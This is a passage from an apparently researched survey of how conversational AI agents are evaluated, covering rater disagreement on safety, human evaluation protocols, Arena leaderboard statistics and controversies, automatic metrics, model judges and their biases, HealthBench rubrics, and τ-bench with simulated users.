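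Sometimes the warning signs are in an earlier chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about serious risks. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring, but such a test would probably miss a rare false alarm.

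### Whose idea of safety?

Every rate so far depends on someone's judgment of which requests and replies are harmful, and people can disagree about this. Aroyo and colleagues collected ratings of LaMDA's conversations in a dataset called DICES. In 30% of the conversations, Google's safety expert saw a problem but the majority of the American crowd raters did not. The reverse happened in 4%.

Whether most raters judge a reply unsafe depends on who the raters are. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which the user mentioned a "lynching tree" and the model replied cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 judged it unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White ones. Safety labels often come from three people. If three were drawn at random from the Black raters, a majority would choose "unsafe" about 79% of the time, compared with 29%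 for three drawn from the White raters.

Group membership usually predicts much less than it did in that case. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. Some of the difference comes from the study's design, because the researchers deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful.

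A developer can settle disagreements by majority vote, as Google did for LaMDA, but this discards the minority's view. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested what this costs. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and used preference training on seven models, handling disagreement in different ways. The table shows the average change in toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini:

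| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, which suggests that the benefit came from preserving the strength of people's objections rather than from having more training examples. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative, because raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, which left few examples. The study did not measure whether the less toxic models also refused more harmless requests.

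Another option is to publish a separate score for each group. This would have revealed the split over the lynching conversation, but the developer would still have to decide whether one group's objection is enough to block a reply. If a single group's objection always blocks a reply, over-refusal will tend to rise with each group added. People within a group also disagree. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group they compared.

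Developers can also write down principles and have raters or models apply them. Sparrow's results partly support this approach. Raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, so some disagreement evidently comes from vague questions. Ali and colleagues object that principles fixed in advance can impose the values of the few people who wrote them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points to one response, Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew its principles from public deliberation. It also describes models that present a range of reasonable views. Presenting several views suits a disputed political question, but when people disagree about whether instructions are too dangerous to give, the agent must either give them or withhold them.

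## Asking people: how human evaluation of dialogue works

A rater's verdict depends partly on the protocol, the rules for what raters see and which question they answer. The same models can rank differently under different protocols, so a win rate means little until the reader knows how the researchers obtained it.

### What a protocol has to settle

In a test with fixed contexts, such as Meena's benchmark, every model continues the same unfinished conversations. Researchers can repeat this test exactly, but it doesn't show how a model follows up on its own earlier replies. Live conversations expose faults such as repetition, but they are harder to compare because each one develops differently and one model may get an easier partner than another. The partner's instructions also matter. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, for example,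 that short conversations don't test long-term memory.

Raters can judge each reply or the whole conversation. Judging replies one at a time shows where a conversation went wrong, but it can miss repetition, such as the same joke told four times. A rating of the whole conversation can account for repetition, but it depends on what the rater remembers. In Smith and colleagues' data, later turns generally had more influence on the final rating than early ones.

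A rating scale scores each model separately, but people tend to judge later systems against the first one they try, and the pool of raters changes. Smith and colleagues found that scores varied so much from day to day that they had to test all their models at the same time. Asking people to choose between two models avoids most of these problems, but it shows only which model is better, and both may be bad.

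Crowdworkers are easy to recruit, and other researchers can repeat a study with similar people. Experts are scarce, but they agree with one another more, which makes small differences between models easier to detect. Neither group necessarily resembles the people who will use the agent. Studying real users avoids this problem, but their requests may have little to do with what the researchers want to know.

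### ACUTE-Eval, step by step

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, combined paired choices with whole conversations. Their method works like this:

1. People chat with each model, and the researchers save the conversations (about 100 per model in most of their tests).
2. A rater sees one conversation from each of two models side by side. The models' turns are in colour and the human partners' turns are in grey, because the rater should ignore the partners.
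3. The rater answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and gives a short reason.
4. The researchers discard raters who never give a reason, or who prefer a weak chatbot to a human in a control comparison.
5. They count each model's wins and use a binomial test to check whether chance could explain the result.

Each rater judges only a few pairs, so that no one person has much influence. As a further check, Li and colleagues compared a model with itself, and the votes split close to 50–50.

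They also tested 13 wordings of the question, using pairs of conversations with an obvious winner. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of raters gave the same answer. Agreement was 86.7% when they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one. These figures are less impressive than they look because each wording had only about 20 raters. If 20 people choose at random, the more popular answer still gets about 59% of the votes on average.

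Researchers can also save money by having a model play both sides of the conversation. This "self-chat" ranked most of the models in the same order as chats with people did. The exception was a model from Hugging Face. It won 55% of comparisons with a simple baseline when people were the partners but only 26% in self-chat, because its self-chat conversations quickly deteriorated. Roller and colleagues used self-chat for some early design choices on BlenderBot and chats with people for the final test.

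### Why no protocol was best

Smith and colleagues compared five protocols on four closely related chatbots. The main one was BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. They compared it with a copy that had no minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without fine-tuning on dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted for six turns each while playing a short invented persona. The table shows how often the main model won when the question was which model people preferred:

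| Protocol | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| The same, with self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate one model's replies at every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one model at the end, from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

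The model without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to a rater who is mid-conversation and can see a better reply, but easier to miss when reading a finished conversation. Raters readily notice differences in length when they see two conversations side by side, but barely notice them when they see one model at a time. Model size had a small effect under every protocol.

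The study assumes that the main model is better, so it treats a protocol as more sensitive if it gives that model a higher win rate. This assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning but doubtful for length, because a protocol that makes length easy to see may only be measuring a preference for long replies. The 93% is also high partly because it is the share of conversations in which the main model won more turns than its rival. Counting the turns individually gives 82%, which is still the highest figure for that comparison.

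### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both answer "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose raters A and B judge whether each of 100 replies is helpful, in two different tests:

| | Mostly good replies | Mixed replies |
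| --- | --- | --- |
| Both answer yes | 80 | 42 |
| Both answer no | 4 | 42 |
| Only A answers yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only B answers yes | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Expected by chance | 79% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

In the first test, each rater answers yes 88% of the time, so they would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of the replies by chance. The raters do much better in the second test, although their raw agreement is the same. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. If both answers are equally common in paired choices, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

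Low agreement can mean careless raters or a vague question, but it can also mean that people want different things. Asking the same raters again later helps separate these causes. If each rater gives the same answer as before, the disagreement is probably real.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a new model would win 55% of comparisons with an old one if everyone voted. To detect a true win rate p with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many comparisons:

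n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55, the top is 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 judgements for each comparison of whole conversations, enough to detect a win rate of about 58%. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, but six judgements by one person in one conversation provide less information than six by different people.

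### The public arena

Few research teams can afford 4,900 comparisons, but a popular website can get them free from its visitors. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one reply or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model from all the votes, so two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

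Arena puts the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings. With these scores, the leader would win 51% of votes against the runner-up, and only about 55% against a model tied for 18th place with 1490. Detecting the 51% win rate in direct comparisons would take about 19,000 votes.

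The margins of error are often larger than the gaps between models' scores. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5, from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4, from 72,099. Their ranges overlap, so it was unclear from the votes which was better. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" with each rank, showing the best and worst positions the margins allow.

Votes also reward style. To adjust for this, Arena's model can include a term for the difference in style between two replies:

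log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ × (difference in style)

Suppose voters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The fit then attributes this advantage to length (γ is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, for the longer reply). A model that wins 60% of its votes only because its replies are longer gets no extra strength. The adjustment cannot distinguish padding from a necessary warning. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site left the adjustment out of its search ranking while it studied those effects.

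In 2026, after Arena began turning some ordinary chats into anonymous comparisons partway through, it found two more biases. Voters favoured the reply on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, perhaps because the style matched. Arena added a term for each bias.

Such corrections would not have prevented the trouble over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025, because the votes were genuine but were for a different version from the one Meta released to the public. An experimental version, whose answers were full of emoji, took second place on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, its answers were longer and more engaging than those of the public version.

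### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had also tried other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena votes and 243 models. They found 27 unnamed Meta variants on the site before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

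Publishing only the best of several variants' scores inflates the result, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance, but a developer could have published only the higher score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger model, the gap was 38 points.

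Private testing also gives developers data, because they see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In January, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word. To measure the effect of training on such data, the team fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

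The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the models that stay. Suppose model B beats model D on 90% of one kind of task but only 20% of another, and D is removed before the second kind becomes common. B's score then reflects its wins on the first kind but not the losses it would have had on the second. Removals were common among both proprietary models (80%) and the others (88% to 89%).

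### The reply and the new rules

Arena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge, so the training experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but Arena's own researchers designed Arena-Hard to predict the site's rankings.

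Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues' paper of reporting 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Including models with downloadable weights raises the paper's estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The main disagreement is about how much private testing helps. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depends on the spread between variants, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

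New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of picking the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only if these voters' favourite is also the best model for other people, and the experimental Llama 4 suggests that it isn't always.

Since then Arena has changed several rules. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns and labeling a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still listed more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of a permitted adjustment. The late October version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*,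 drops that example but still allows adjustments.

The October policy does not adopt the paper's two most important proposals, a ban on withholding scores and a fixed limit on private variants. Developers may still test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results with them privately.

Arena also has a commercial interest in the developers it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. This is a good reason for outsiders to be able to check Arena's scores, though it isn't evidence that they are biased. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

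### Who votes, and on what

Arena's users are self-selected, and many are software developers. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix of requests also changes over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena classifies only 5.5% of requests as expert-level.

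The mix of voters can decide which model wins. Suppose 60% of developers prefer model A to model B, but only 35% of everyone else does. If 80% of voters are developers, A wins with 55% of the votes. If half are developers, A loses with 47.5%, even though neither model has changed.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records who the raters are. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US that match the census. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants first wrote down their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then typed a request and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

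Each rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can calculate a ranking for one country or age group, or check whether people give higher ratings to the behaviour they said they wanted. The participants came from 75 countries, but they were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so they don't represent the world's population. The later turns contain replies only from each person's favourite model, so researchers can't tell from them how the other models would have done.

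In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, but Community Alignment's raters did not. Differences between the raters may explain this, though the two groups also judged different conversations.

### What a quick reading misses

Users can judge a poem as soon as they read it, but those who ask whether two medicines are safe together usually don't know enough to judge the answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. That is close to the truth for expert facts, as Sharma and colleagues' results on hard misconceptions suggest, but it goes too far for requests whose results people can check, such as code they can run.

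False premises can mislead voters in a similar way. In March 2026, Arena reported a test of more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises and no valid answer. The share of replies that clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91% across models. A voter who believes the premise may well prefer a model that answers as if it were true.

More votes don't help here, because they only measure the same mistake more precisely. Developers can instead ask users whether a reply suits them and experts whether it is correct. Checking correctness is slow. The postgraduates who checked HalluHard's judge needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking one claim per reply in 780 pairs of replies would take 130 hours.

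## Automatic metrics, model judges and simulated users

One comparison by people takes 130 hours, so developers can't run one for every change they make to an agent. They do most of their everyday testing with programs instead. The oldest method counts how many words the agent's reply shares with a reference, which is a reply written by a person.

### Counting shared words

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The table shows how three replies score against it, the first from the paper and the other two invented.

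| Reply | F1 | BLEU-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 | 0 |
| "I'd rather do something active." | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." | 0.89 | 0.82 |

F1 combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts matching runs of words. BLEU-2 multiplies the share of single words that match by the share of word pairs that match, takes the square root, and lowers the result for replies shorter than the reference. The first two replies are good, but one scores zero because it accepts the invitation that the reference declines. The third scores highest even though it contradicts itself.

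Word overlap works better in translation, where good answers tend to resemble one another. To test it on conversation, Liu and colleagues compared several metrics with people's ratings of replies on Twitter and in technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. BLEU-2 had the highest correlation on Twitter, 0.36, but this fell to 0.20 when the researchers ignored punctuation and very common words. On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation clearly different from zero. When the researchers split the human judges into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

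Overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) wrote a program that answered every message with the ten most common tokens in a dataset, including "the", "that" and a comma. It scored 3.6 F1 points higher than a model trained on the dataset.

"USR: An Unsupervised and Reference Free Evaluation Metric for Dialog Generation" introduces a metric that scores a reply without comparing it to a reference. One part of USR hides each word of the reply in turn and checks how well a language model can predict it, to measure how natural the reply is. Another part is a model trained to distinguish the real reply in a conversation from one picked at random. Bland replies often appear as both real and random examples, so they get middling scores. USR's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.47 on another, compared with 0.34 and 0.25 for the best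 word-overlap metric. USR also ranked the dialogue systems in the same order as people did, but there were only five systems on one dataset and four on the other.

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), the same researchers introduced FED, which scores a reply by how the next speaker might react. If DialoGPT is more likely to continue with "Wow! Very interesting" than with "That's really boring", the reply counts as interesting. FED's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.44 for whole conversations but only 0.21 for single replies. It barely detected inconsistency, probably because DialoGPT was trained on Reddit, where people rarely point out that a speaker has contradicted an earlier message.

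### Asking a model to judge

By 2023 language models were good enough that researchers could simply ask one for a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A model judge works like this:

1. Software puts the judging instructions, the user's question and one or two replies into a prompt.
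2. The judge writes an explanation and a verdict, which is either a score out of 10 or a choice between the two replies, with ties allowed.
3. If the verdict is a choice, the software asks again with the replies in the opposite order. A reply wins only if the judge picks it both times, and otherwise the result is a tie.
4. For a follow-up question, the judge receives both conversations in full. When Zheng and colleagues put each turn in a separate prompt, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier reply that a question referred to.

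When there are many models, scoring replies one at a time requires fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But it can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

GPT-4 agreed with human experts, mostly graduate students, on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. If we include ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Many of the choices were also easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. When two models were close in quality, as they usually are when a developer tests a small improvement, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time.

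MT-Bench is now of little use for comparing strong models. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, so later models could score at most about one point higher.

Model judges have trouble when they need to know the right answer to assess a reply. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some to problems it could solve when asked separately. This fell to 3 when the prompt included an answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. *JudgeBench* (2024) used harder pairs of replies in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o picked the correct one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its prompt told it to write its own answer first.

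Newer judges can be too generous as well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected customer-service conversations from real people for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the participants did, by 18% of the rating scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. A judge that overrates every agent equally can still rank them correctly, but its scores don't show how satisfied users would be.

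### Position, style and length

Zheng and colleagues tested judges for three biases. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. Judging each pair in both orders removes this bias but turns many comparisons into ties.

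To test whether judges favour longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The evidence that judges favour their own style was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to settle the question.

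The length bias affected AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise replies and 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones.

Their correction works like Arena's adjustment for style. It is a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributed to the judge's verdicts:

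log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The first term is the difference in quality between the two models, and the last accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. In the middle term, φ is the strength of the judge's length bias, and tanh levels off, so extra length adds little once a reply is already much longer than the other. To get the corrected win rate, the program sets the middle term to zero, as if both replies had the same length.

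Suppose the quality term is −0.2, φ is 1, the replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds are −0.2 + 0.76 = 0.56, a win rate of 64%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2, a win rate of 45%, so the model loses to the baseline more often than it wins.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that developers could move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it aimed for. Like Arena's adjustment, the regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail.

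### Grading by expert checklist

Model judges are more reliable when they have specific criteria to check. For HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for replies to 5,000 health conversations, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the model judge decides only whether a reply meets it.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. About 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation. The rest were "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals. Around 70% of all the criteria described something a reply should include, and 30% something it should avoid. The median conversation had 12 criteria.

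A reply's score is the sum of the points it earns, including any negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. The rubric rewards used in training are calculated the same way.

OpenAI used macro-F1 to compare its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would do badly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from repeating the test on 3,000 responses. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

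That result covers only the 34 consensus criteria, though, and most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. The physicians' own verdicts can also be uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

The choice of grader also changes the scores. When *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model Gemma-4-31B, the same agent scored 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria, but the new grader was more lenient on the specific ones. No single correction can fix both differences, so HealthBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same grader. *GAPS* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the physicians chose the point values without a stated rationale or any formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. A reply could therefore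 lose more points for omitting something one physician valued than for omitting something a clinical guideline requires.

### Keeping track of contradictions

A judge that reads a long conversation can miss a reply that contradicts an earlier one. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, tried to catch such contradictions by keeping an explicit record of what the agent has claimed. At each turn, a language model extracts claims in three parts, such as "skipping breakfast", "slows" and "metabolism". A program adds them to a graph, a network of things joined by relations, and gives the turn three scores from 0 to 1:

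- Relevance is how closely some sentence in the reply matches the question in meaning.
- Consistency is how well the new claims connect to the ones already in the graph.
- Logic is 1 minus the program's confidence that a new claim contradicts an old one. The program looks for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", changed numbers and similar conflicts.

In the paper's example, the agent first claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolic rate" with "metabolism", finds a negation, and sets the logic score to 0.05. The weighted score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.615, just above the pass mark of 0.60. But another rule caps the weighted score at 0.40 when the logic score is below 0.60, so the turn fails, and the program lists the two conflicting claims. If the user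 had asked for the change, for example by requesting a new slogan, the program would have ignored the old claim.

The example also contains a false alarm. In the third turn, the agent adds that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, but the program gives the turn 0.55 for logic. By the paper's rule, the turn should also fail, but the paper describes it as passing.

On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations correlated at 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o reading the full history. SKG-Eval cost $0.71 per 1,000 turns and GPT-4o cost $27.10. The evidence on contradictions is weaker because it comes from six conversations that Shil and Samui wrote to trigger their own detectors. On those, a model judge gave six agents nearly perfect scores, from 0.95 to 0.99, while SKG-Eval's scores ranged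 from 0.71 to 0.77.

SKG-Eval checks whether an agent's statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. If the agent's first claim about breakfast was wrong and it later corrected the claim without being asked, it would fail the turn containing the correction.

### Did the agent do the job?

When an agent can act, for example by changing an order, a test can check the result instead of the wording. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for customer service in a shop and at an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools to read and change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see.

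In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can take any course as long as it passes these checks. But an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for instance by returning the bottle before the customer confirms.

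GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Without the policy, its score fell by 4.4 points on the shop tasks, where common sense was often enough, and by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess.

A company needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues also measured the chance that k tries at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

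pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task with three successes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark averages this result over all tasks.

Reliability falls quickly as k grows. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For GPT-4o in the shop, that chance was just under 25%. It would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard, with a 61.2% chance of success. So GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and failed often on others. A company can deal with this more easily than with random failures, provided it can tell which tasks the agent does reliably.

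Later versions make the customer more realistic. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms domain where the customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step instead of doing it alone. Agents performed significantly worse when they had to do this. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives customers different personalities and adds telehealth, for a total of 218 tasks.

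### How realistic are simulated users?

A simulated customer is always available and cost Yao and colleagues only about $0.23 per task, but it doesn't behave much like a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared the two systematically and found consistent differences. Two studies from 2026 tested how much this matters by putting real people into τ-bench.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed 67% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Developers who compare agents tested with different simulated users could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

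The researchers then recruited people in four countries for 18 tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o had succeeded half the time on average with a simulated customer. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages were close because errors on individual tasks partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, while on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39% of people. Part of this may be luck, because each task's difficulty rating came from only five runs, and a task that the agent fails five times in a row will often look easier when retried.

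The agent's success also varied with the participant's dialect, which the averages don't show. It succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The simulated customer also predicted the agent's results less accurately for AAVE speakers, so a developer who relied on it would be least likely to notice problems where they were most common.

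Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. Their index scores similarity from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures, including style, how much information users give at once, how they react to errors and how they rate the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and models trained to imitate users did worse than most general ones.

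The simulated users were too polite and too similar to one another, and they gave most of their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and found that it made agents succeed more often than they did with people. The simulated users that Laban and colleagues used to split instructions into pieces were similarly cooperative.

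Even these comparisons probably understate the difference. The participants were crowdworkers following a script about someone else's order, and a customer who has lost real money is likely to be less patient and less clear. The database check is also limited, because passing it had little to do with how good the participants thought the conversation was.

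## Do better scores mean more help for real users?

A database check shows whether an agent handled a return correctly, but not whether the customer would have managed as well without it. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who use the agent with people who don't.

### What each kind of study can show

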